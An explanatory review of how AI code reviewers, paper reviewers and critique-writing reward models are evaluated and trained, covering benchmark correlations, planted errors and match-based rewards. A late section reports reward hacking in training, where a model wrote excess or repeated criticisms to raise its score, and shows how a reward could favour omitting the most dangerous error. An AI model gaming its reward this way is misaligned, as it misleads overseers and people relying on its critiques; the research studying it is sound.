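Suppose two imperfect references rank a group of tools. If the errors in one have nothing to do with the errors in the other, the rankings should resemble each other only as far as both reflect some real quality of the tools. In the simplest case:

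- Correlation between references A and B = correlation of A with the real quality × correlation of B with the real quality

If each reference correlated at 0.83 with the real quality, for example, they would correlate at 0.69 with each other. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made the general argument in 1955 about tests of traits that nobody can observe directly.

The argument fails if the references share errors. If two panels of reviewers both overlook data leaks, their rankings can agree perfectly without accounting for them. Agreement also doesn't show what quality both references are measuring, which matters for the code-review results below.

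### Developers' fixes and experts' lists

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on code-review tools in CodeReviewBench. One of their references is how developers on GitHub responded to the tools' reviews. The researchers collected more than 500,000 pull requests that 18 AI tools had reviewed. For each one, GPT-5 Nano listed the tool's suggestions and the problems the developer fixed afterwards, then matched the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions the developer acted on, and recall is the share of fixed problems the tool had pointed out.

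More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, so nobody can tell whether the developer rejected the suggestions or never read them. The default filters remove these pull requests and those opened by bots, leaving 41% of the data.

The other reference is the experts' list of 136 issues. All the tools reviewed the same 50 pull requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the matching. The two references differ in the code under review, the judge model and the people who decide what counts as a problem.

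Eleven tools have scores against both. The table shows the Spearman (rank) correlation between the two, where 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation between the two rankings | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | **0.69** | 0.019 |
| F0.3 | 0.66 | – |
| F0.5 | 0.55 | – |
| F1 | **−0.05** | 0.873 |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.096 |
| Precision ÷ recall | 0.60 | 0.051 |

Zhang and colleagues had predicted that precision rankings would hold under both references, because developers ignore low-value suggestions and experts leave them off their lists, so these suggestions lower precision either way. They expected recall rankings to agree less, because a developer fixes what matters to the project that week, while an expert tries to list everything. F1 rankings would then differ too, because F1 includes recall.

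Disagreement about recall doesn't fully explain these numbers. The rankings by recall agree nearly as well as the rankings by precision, and with 11 tools the difference between 0.53 and 0.69 means little. The rankings by F1 agree far less than either, even though F1 combines the two measures.

A second part of their explanation works better. Precision averages 1.53 times recall against the developers' fixes, but only 0.78 times recall against the experts' list, and F1 depends most on whichever of the two is lower. With the developers' fixes as the reference, a small gain in recall raises F1 about 2.3 times as much as an equal gain in precision (1.53²), so F1 mainly rewards covering more of the fixes. With the experts' list, precision counts about 1.6 times as much as recall, so F1 mainly rewards leaving out comments that match nothing on the list.

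Two invented tools with similar ratios show how this can reverse a ranking:

| Tool | Developers' fixes: precision, recall, F1 | Experts' list: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Few comments | 0.70, 0.35, **0.47** | 0.50, 0.45, **0.47** |
| Many comments | 0.55, 0.50, **0.52** | 0.30, 0.60, **0.40** |

The tool with few comments has higher precision on both benchmarks, and the other tool has higher recall on both. The ranking by F1, however, changes with the reference.

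F1 was more consistent across the two benchmarks when Zhang and colleagues followed one tool over time. They had expert-list scores from before and after five product updates that had changed a tool's F1 on GitHub. For each update, F1 moved in the same direction on both benchmarks, and for four of the five, the changes differed by at most 3 percentage points. F1 may therefore be reasonable for checking whether an update improved a tool, even if it is poor for comparing that tool with a competitor.

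### How firm is the agreement?

The 95% confidence interval for the precision correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the true agreement could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The correlation stays positive when any single tool is left out. It rises to 0.78 without Qodo, which ranked 10th on GitHub and 5th on the experts' list. About two thirds of Qodo's GitHub data came from an old version that scored 13 percentage points lower.

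The F1 result is no more certain. A standard approximation gives an interval around −0.05 of about −0.6 to 0.6. The data show no sign that F1 rankings carry over, but they don't rule out moderate agreement.

The researchers also have commercial ties to the outcome. Most work at Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and some work at Greptile or Augment, whose tools it ranks. The experts' list builds on data that those two companies published, though Zhang and colleagues audited and revised the data first. The choice of measure affects Greptile's standing, since it ranks second among the 11 tools on precision against developers' fixes but sixth on F1.

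As another check, experts judged 150 of the tools' comments without seeing how the developers had responded, and found that 60.7% identified a real issue. Across 11 tools, this share correlated with precision on GitHub at 0.688. This is useful because the experts judged whether a comment was right, not whether someone acted on it.

However, the experts saw only 6 to 32 comments per tool. For Cubic, they judged four of six comments accurate. The correlation between precision and accuracy would have been 0.44 if they had accepted three and 0.77 if they had accepted five. Because one verdict can change the correlation this much, the result supports only a loose link between the two measures.

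### What the experts' list left out

The experts' list has gaps. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar comments that had counted as errors and found 41 clusters, equivalent to about 30% of the list, in which at least three independent tool families flagged the same problem. Many of the largest clusters described real bugs. Ten tools flagged an off-by-one error in code that orders page elements, and five flagged unfiltered HTML that would let an attacker run scripts in a user's browser.

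These gaps make the list of issues too short, which lowers a tool's precision and inflates its recall. Some of the clusters may be mistakes that similar tools share. Others are valid but minor, and the experts may have left them out on purpose.

The list also includes items that perhaps don't belong. All 20 tools missed the same six issues, but four of those were minor style concerns that an experienced reviewer would probably skip. At least three other issues were wrong or debatable. One was a Python 3.13 feature listed as a mistake, although the project targets Python 3.13.

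### Is precision the better measure?

Precision can rank tools consistently and still leave out most of what a user needs, so these correlations alone don't show that evaluators should rank tools by it.

The last row of the correlation table shows that the ratio of precision to recall is almost as consistent across the two references as precision is, so the same tools appear cautious under both. Precision could be consistent partly because a tool that makes only safe suggestions does so everywhere. The expert judgments make it unlikely that precision reflects only caution, but they don't cover the problems that a cautious tool never mentions.

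Fifteen tools missed many of the problems that developers fixed, with a median recall of 35.5%. Recall was hardly better for critical issues (37.7%) than for minor ones (35.4%). Even these figures leave out every problem that both the tool and the developer missed.

The tools that lead on precision are mostly different from those that lead on recall:

| Rank | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F2 | Recall |
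|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cubic | Cubic | Cubic | CodeRabbit | CodeRabbit |
| 2 | Greptile | Greptile | Qodo | Cubic | Qodo |
| 3 | Cursor | Gemini | Gemini | Qodo | Cubic |
| 4 | Graphite | Cursor | CodeRabbit | Sourcery | Sourcery |
| 5 | Codex | Qodo | Claude | Claude | Claude |

Only Cubic is in every column, and ten of the 15 tools appear in at least one. The rankings by F0.5 and F2 have a correlation of 0.27, even though they use the same data and the same reference. A team that wants few interruptions should therefore choose a different tool from a team that worries about missed bugs, even if different references produce similar rankings on each metric.

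Precision measured against developers' fixes also depends on how easy a comment is to act on. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied what developers did with 54,713 review comments from Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included replacement code they could apply directly, and on 64.6% of the others. The odds of a developer acting on a comment with such code were still 1.62 times as high after the researchers accounted for length, clarity and type of explanation. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* also found that developers were more likely to adopt short comments with a high proportion of code.

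Comments with no explanation did best, at 83.7%. Of these, 89% concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and names, which need little explanation and are easy to fix. A tool could therefore raise its precision by suggesting only small corrections, or by attaching code to its existing findings.

Developers also leave valid comments unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 of them, developers rejected the comment as incorrect. In another 44, they accepted the point but postponed the work or judged the flaw a reasonable trade-off. CodeReviewBench would count the comments in both groups as errors, unless the postponed fix arrived in the same pull request.

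The model that Cynthia and colleagues built from comment features could barely predict which comments developers would act on, scoring 0.58 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. How easy a comment is to act on has some influence, but most of the variation has other causes, which may include whether the comment was right.

### Planting errors in papers

An evaluator can measure recall without relying on what humans noticed by putting errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewer finds. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 74 papers in eight fields, from genomics to theoretical computer science. They planted small changes to formulas, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments.

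A program finds suitable passages, and a language model rewrites some of them to contain an error. Another program removes edits that break the document or overlap. A second language model then rejects edits that look like typos or aren't real errors, and the remaining edits go into the paper. The researchers checked 40 planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

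A reviewer gets credit only if it quotes the altered passage and a judge model decides that its explanation identifies the planted error. On a subset of 24 papers, the best system, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, found 71.6% of the planted errors overall, with 85.2% of the experimental flaws but only 47.3% of the changed formulas. Together, the six models that the researchers ran in OpenAIReview caught 83.3%.

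Nguyen and colleagues also used the strong and weak papers mentioned earlier as a completely different reference. They paired each weak paper with strong ones and measured how often a system made more comments on the weak one, with 0.5 expected by chance.

| System | Comments per real paper | Picks out the weaker paper | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | **0.83** | **71.6%** |
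| Reviewer3 | 7.4 | 0.80 | 26.5% |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.7 | 0.80 | 31.0% |
| 'coarse, Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4 | 0.66 | 12.8% |

Reviewer3, a commercial service, is almost level with the best system at picking out weaker papers but far behind at finding planted errors. It gives authors a short list of priorities, which may leave out a planted error even if the system noticed it. A model's ranking also depends on the measure. Within OpenAIReview, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked last of the six models at picking out weaker papers but third at finding planted errors.

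Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again came first, finding 71 of them, and Reviewer3 came last, finding 30. This supports the ranking that Nguyen and colleagues found, but reviewers can score higher on both tests by listing as much as possible, so a test without that bias would give stronger support.

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A test that only altered existing text would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, and the final set came from several rounds of making the errors harder. A recall of 71% therefore depends partly on how difficult the evaluator made the test.

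### Why a planted list can't measure precision

A comment that matches no planted error may still describe a real flaw in the paper, so counting it as wrong would be misleading. If all unmatched comments in Litvak's data were counted as wrong, GPT-5.5's precision would be about 14% (71 errors found in 512 comments) and Reviewer3's would be 24% (30 in 125). Reviewer3 would have the highest precision of the 11 systems despite having the lowest recall, though nobody knows how many of the unmatched comments were right.

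Scoring by recall alone rewards long reviews, so *FLAWS* (2025), an earlier benchmark with 713 pairs of papers and planted errors, limits the number of guesses. A model ranks the passages most likely to contain the error, and only the top few count. Each planted error undermines one of the paper's main claims, so the limit favors models that can tell a fatal error from a minor one.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 machine-learning papers. Their reviewing system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. They then tested the system on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of a real error. It raised a similar concern in 26.1% of cases and identified the exact error in 16.1%.

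Some of this drop probably comes from the change in subject matter, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics. Even so, a developer who had only the planted-error score would greatly overestimate the system.

Teo and colleagues also measured how closely each system's choice of topics resembled that of human reviewers. Of the four systems they compared, the method from Liang and colleagues' 2023 study was the closest match overall, but it found the fewest errors in withdrawn papers (5.2% by the looser standard). Teo and colleagues' own system found the most errors but ranked third in resemblance to humans. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same systems depending on which reference they used. Because the systems ran on different language models, these results don't prove that imitating human priorities makes a reviewer worse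 at finding errors.

### Comments that a good reviewer shouldn't repeat

An evaluator can test whether a model repeats human reviewers' mistakes by measuring how much the model's comments overlap with a reference set of bad comments, where less overlap should be better.

*LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReviewCritique, a dataset of 380 human reviews of 100 papers on language processing. Forty researchers annotated the reviews sentence by sentence. Two people worked independently on the reviews of each paper, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. They marked 713 of 11,376 segments (6.3%) as deficient, and 71.6% of the reviews contained at least one deficient segment. The most common faults were misunderstanding the paper, overlooking something it said and lacking the necessary expertise.

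Du and colleagues counted false statements as "deficient", along with remarks that were offensive, gave the authors nothing they could act on or lacked evidence, such as a complaint about missing related work that didn't name any of it. A model that repeats such a complaint may be right about the paper but still unhelpful.

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, used 1,374 valid and 364 invalid segments from this dataset to test a system in which some AI agents criticize a paper and another defends it. Criticisms that don't survive the exchange are dropped. The researchers noticed that a model can have a low overlap with invalid comments simply because it writes nonsense, so they adjusted the score:

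- Adjusted score = F1 against invalid comments ÷ (precision against valid comments × recall against valid comments)

A lower score is better. The published figures are about ten times this ratio.

| System | F1 against valid comments | F1 against invalid comments | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGPaper | **50.2** | about 40.0 | **14.9** |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 41.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.9 | **22.9** | 19.7 |
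| MARG | 45.1 | 42.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 29.5 | 25.1 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that DIAGPaper is the best at rejecting invalid criticism. Their table omits DIAGPaper's F1 against invalid comments, but the formula implies about 40.0, only slightly below GPT-4o's 41.1. Most of DIAGPaper's advantage on the adjusted score therefore comes from matching more valid comments rather than repeating fewer invalid ones.

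The formula gives better scores to systems that match more comments, both valid and invalid. Suppose a system has an F1 of 0.2 against invalid comments, and a precision and recall of 0.25 each against valid ones. Its ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.0625 = 3.2. If all three scores double, the ratio falls to 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6. The system then looks twice as good at avoiding mistakes, even though its overlap with invalid comments has doubled.

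Dividing F1 against valid comments by F1 against invalid ones, a simpler formula, would change the winner to Qwen, with 1.44 against 1.26 for DIAGPaper and 1.12 for GPT-4o. That ranking is also hard to trust, because Zou and colleagues attribute Qwen's low overlap to noisy output that matches neither kind of comment well.

Three doctoral students also judged 50 criticisms, from DIAGPaper and four other systems, that had little in common with any human comment. They found 88.9% of DIAGPaper's criticisms valid, the same share as Reviewer2's, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's and 62.5% of MARG's. Each system had only about ten criticisms, so one verdict changes its figure by roughly ten percentage points. DIAGPaper's most common fault was asking for work beyond a paper's aims, such as large extra experiments. The students thought authors could realistically address 67.8% of its criticisms, compared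 with 85.7% of GPT-4o's.

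## Training models to match human critiques

Training a model on a match score makes any high-scoring text more likely, whether or not it is good criticism. A flaw in the score therefore changes the model itself, whereas in a comparison of finished systems it can produce a wrong ranking.

The clearest evidence comes from generative reward models, which compare two AI answers, write a critique and name the better answer. Their critiques are scored against a single human critique of the same two answers instead of a consensus, but the calculation is much the same.

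### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct verdicts, so a model can earn the reward with a lucky guess and a bad critique. Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human also preferred the first, because the second contained historical errors. Training on the verdict alone would reinforce the model's mistaken claim that both answers were correct.

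In tests, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, compared with 44% for a smaller model trained on verdicts. On mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers to guess the right one.

One remedy would be to ask a judge model directly whether a critique is correct. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and compared this method with matching each critique against a human one. The table shows how many critiques each method classified correctly.

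| Judge model | Direct judgment | F1 over all points | F1 over key arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 42 | **45** |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 38 | **42** |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | **37** | 36 |

Matching did better with every judge model. In Kim and colleagues' study of peer review, by contrast, matched comments were correct only slightly more often than unmatched ones. A likely reason is that a comparison of two short answers often depends on one or two differences, while a paper can have dozens of separate problems.

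Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini with key arguments, partly because it was cheaper than Gemini. Its accuracy was 86%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because the sample was small.

### How RM-NLHF calculates the reward

Their method, RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback), appeared in January 2026. It scores each critique in five steps:

1. The model reads a request and two answers, writes a critique and names the better answer.
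2. GPT-5 mini checks whether the critique makes the same point several times. If it does, its F1 is 0.
3. GPT-5 mini counts the key arguments in the human critique, which are reasons strong enough to decide the comparison alone. If the human found a fatal error, only that error counts.
4. It counts the key arguments in the model's critique and looks for matches. A match must make the same point about the same answer, and each of the model's arguments can match only once.
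5. It calculates precision, recall and F1 from these counts.

The reward combines F1 with the verdict. The size of the bonus, λ, is a setting between 0 and 1.

| Model's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

The model writes eight critiques of each pair of answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight name the right answer, they earn the same reward for their verdicts, but the bonus can still make their total rewards differ.

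Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs have human critiques. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward that a critique would have earned. It learns from the pairs with human critiques and keeps learning during training, because the first model's critiques change as that model improves. In a smaller experiment, where half the pairs had human critiques, average accuracy was 53.5% without MetaRM, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM and 55.5% with one that kept learning.

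### What the human critiques added

Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the bonus to measure its effect. The table shows how often each version chose the better answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RM-NLHF | **63.4%** |
| Bonus possible even with a wrong verdict | 62.8% |
| No bonus for the critique | 61.6% |

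The bonus therefore adds 1.9 percentage points. The gain appears to be 3.2 points in the published table because the average for the full version, 64.8%, leaves out one of the seven benchmarks, on which the model did poorly. Full RM-NLHF also beats RRM, another model trained from the same base model, by 4.5 points. More than half of that lead remains without the bonus, so that part must come from something else, such as the training data.

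Li and colleagues, who developed EnGRICH, later found even less benefit when they trained two other base models with RM-NLHF on a smaller dataset. Average accuracy was 66.3% for one model, up from 65.9% with training on verdicts alone, and 67.2% for the other, down from 67.4%.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were useful for revising answers. RM-NLHF picked the two best answers to each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer with instructions to change only what a critique called for. On 164 programming problems, 87.2% of the revised answers were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with those of a model trained only on verdicts. On mathematics, the difference was 1.4 points. Since RM-NLHF chose the answers for both, the difference comes from the critiques, although on programming it amounts to only eight problems.

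### EnGRICH scores a critique against a rubric

Li and colleagues objected that RM-NLHF reduces a detailed human critique to one number. EnGRICH, from October 2026, uses the human critiques to train a model that writes a rubric for each pair of answers, with one to five points that a good critique should cover. A second model labels how the critique handles each point:

- match, if the critique covers it completely and correctly
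- missing, if the critique omits it or covers it only vaguely or partly
- incorrect, if the critique contradicts it

With *m* matches, *u* missing points and *e* incorrect ones, the score is:

- Keypoint-F1 = 2*m* ÷ (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Suppose a critique matches three of five points, misses one and gets one wrong. Its score is 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had omitted the point it got wrong, the score would be 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, so a mistake lowers the score more than an omission. Covering the point correctly would have raised it further, to 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89.

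As in RM-NLHF, the critique adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct. The reward is then 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, with no threshold, so even small improvements in F1 raise the reward.

EnGRICH also uses the labels when all eight critiques reach the wrong verdict, which would otherwise leave the model nothing to learn from. The model revises one of its failed critiques using the rubric and the labels, without seeing the correct verdict. If the revision identifies the better answer, it replaces the failed critique in training.

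Human critiques were available for 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. For the other 48,000, the rubric was a prediction of what a person would have said. The rubric writer kept learning during training, partly from whether its rubrics gave higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B, with average accuracy calculated from the seven published benchmark scores. A critique counts as flawed here if its F1 against a human critique is 0.5 or less.

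| Version | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | **70.3%** | **17.1%** |
| No revision of failed critiques | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Only verdicts rewarded on the 48,000 pairs | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric writer stops learning | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Training on verdicts alone | 67.4% | – |

Full EnGRICH scores 2.9 points higher than training on verdicts when the base model is Gemma, and 3.3 points higher when it is Qwen3-4B. But with a rubric writer that had stopped learning, Gemma did slightly worse than with no rubric, so a poor prediction of human criticism may be worse than no prediction.

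The last column is weaker evidence of better critiques than it looks, because it measures resemblance to human critiques, which the training was designed to increase. The accuracy figures are more independent, but they test only the verdicts.

### Do EnGRICH's critiques improve the answers?

A critique that helps someone correct an answer is useful even if it does not resemble a human's. Li and colleagues tested whether the reward model's critiques helped two models that had not taken part in the training, Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3 14B, correct their answers. Each wrote eight answers to every question in sets of mathematics, programming and general tasks. The reward model compared the answers in a knockout tournament, chose two and wrote a critique of them. The model that had written the answers then wrote a final version and was told to change only what the critique called for.

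Li and colleagues report that EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements than those of models trained with RM-NLHF or on verdicts alone. However, they compared the final version with an answer written directly, not one chosen from eight, so a reward model that picks better answers would do well even if its critiques were useless. Each reward model also chose its own pair of answers, so the test can't separate skill at picking answers from skill at critiquing them, as Wang and colleagues' version did. Giving every reward model the same two answers would fix this.

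In another test, Li and colleagues used the reward models to train a small chatbot. The chatbot trained with EnGRICH followed all of a prompt's checkable instructions 87.1% of the time, compared with 83.7% for one trained with the verdict-only model. This is good evidence for EnGRICH's verdicts, but the training did not use the text of its critiques.

### Repetition, silence and safe points

Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall alone, and the model learned to write too many criticisms. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. When they rewarded F1 and trained for a long time, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its critiques became very long, and its reward for matching rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

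They responded with the repetition check in step 2. Repetition should already have been useless because each argument can match only once, so the model was probably exploiting mistakes by GPT-5 mini or MetaRM. The check applies directly only to pairs with a human critique, and MetaRM has to learn from those pairs to penalize repetition in the others.

Keeping the verdict in the reward is another safeguard. When Wang and colleagues used only MetaRM's prediction as the reward for the pairs without human critiques, one base model improved slightly, but another scored 35.6% on RewardBench 2, a demanding benchmark, compared with 52.0% when the verdict also counted.

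Other effects follow from the formulas, but neither team measured them. Suppose a human critique makes two key arguments and EnGRICH's rubric contains the same two. Every new point in the table is important enough to count as a key argument.

| Model's critique | RM-NLHF: F1 | RM-NLHF: bonus | EnGRICH: Keypoint-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both human points | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Both, and three correct new points | 0.57 | yes | 1 |
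| Both, and four correct new points | 0.50 | no | 1 |
| Both, and four false new points | 0.50 | no | 1 |
| One human point, nothing on the other | 0.67 | yes | 0.67 |
| One human point, a false claim about the other | 0.50 | no | 0.50 |

Under RM-NLHF, a critique can make up to three correct points that the human omitted and still earn the bonus, but with a fourth it gets no bonus. The limit is stricter when the human named a fatal error, because the reference then contains only that argument. A critique that includes this error can make only one other key argument, since a second would lower its F1 to 0.5 and lose the bonus.

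The bonus favours the points that people are most likely to make. Suppose an answer to a medical question contains a false date, an unsupported claim and a unit error that makes a drug dose dangerous. If 60% of human critics would name the date as the fatal error, 30% the claim and 10% the dose, a critique has the best chance of earning the bonus, 90%, if it names the date and the claim and omits the dose error, the most dangerous mistake.

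EnGRICH scores only the points in the rubric, so it neither penalizes nor credits correct new points. It also doesn't penalize false claims outside the rubric, so a model could list every criticism it can generate to cover more of the rubric. EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from the other methods, so this apparently did not happen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate reward hacking, meaning ways of raising the score without doing the task better.

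RM-NLHF is more likely to reward vague critiques, because its matching instructions do not require the model to be as specific as the human. "The second answer is inaccurate" might match a detailed account of the inaccuracy. Under EnGRICH's instructions, vague coverage of a point counts as missing. If the rubric lists a multiplication error in an answer, a critique that calls the answer "less detailed" gets no credit.

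RM-NLHF's critiques seem to have become less generic. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on verdicts. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. But a wider vocabulary doesn't show that the criticisms were right, and neither team counted correct points that the human critic had missed.

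Neither team trained a reviewer of scientific papers with a match reward. GoodPoint-SFT improved mainly on points that human reviewers had also made, but it learned by imitating their comments, not from a match reward.

It is also possible to tune reviews to agree with humans without any training. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, had six models review 984 submissions to a platform for language-technology papers, using five different prompts. The correlation between GPT-5.4's overall ratings and the closest human rating was 0.25 on average, but 0.38 with the best prompt. A developer who reported only the best prompt would make the same model look much closer to human reviewers. These figures concern ratings, and whether comment matches are as easy to raise is still an open question. (The "gaming" that Hatzel and colleagues studied consisted of editing papers to please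 an AI reviewer, so it doesn't bear on this question.)

### CriticGPT and the choice of balance

An earlier project trained a critic on human ratings instead of matches. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. They recorded whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT on those predictions.

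Because people rated the whole critique, a correct point could raise the rating even if nobody had thought of it before. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Scoring CriticGPT by how well it matched the first person's review would have counted all of these findings as mistakes.

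Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more precise, but it could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT on bugs that people had found in real ChatGPT answers. The reward may not be the only reason it was less complete, because CriticGPT also had less training. CriticGPT was more precise and more complete than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

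McAleese and colleagues left the balance open by adding a search step. CriticGPT writes 28 critiques of each piece of code, and the program picks the one with the highest total:

- Total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

Suppose a critique of two passages has a score of 1.0 and a critique of five has a score of 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. OpenAI describes adjusting the bonus as a way to configure the trade-off between precision and recall, and it requires no retraining. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than the search at any setting, inventing fewer problems at the same level of completeness.

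OpenAI later built a code reviewer that can open a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put precision ahead of recall because developers stop using a noisy tool, though users can instruct the reviewer to report more. Their rule for whether a comment is worth making depends on its chance of being correct and on three costs: *S*, the cost that a correct comment saves, *V*, the cost of checking it, and *F*, the harm from a false alarm. A comment is worth making if:

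- Chance of being correct > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*)

Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another ten. The comment is then worth making if it has at least about a 21% chance of being correct. A comment that would save only four minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Unlike a match reward, this rule doesn't depend on whether another reviewer would make the same comment.

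The reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day by October 2025, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. When a reviewer's judgments serve as a reward for training code-writing models, Trębacz and colleagues prefer instead to catch as many mistakes as possible, even with more false alarms.

The researchers still needed known bugs to measure recall, so they tested the reviewer on problems people had already confirmed. They note that this test can't verify anything new the reviewer finds when given more time to think, so a person has to check it.
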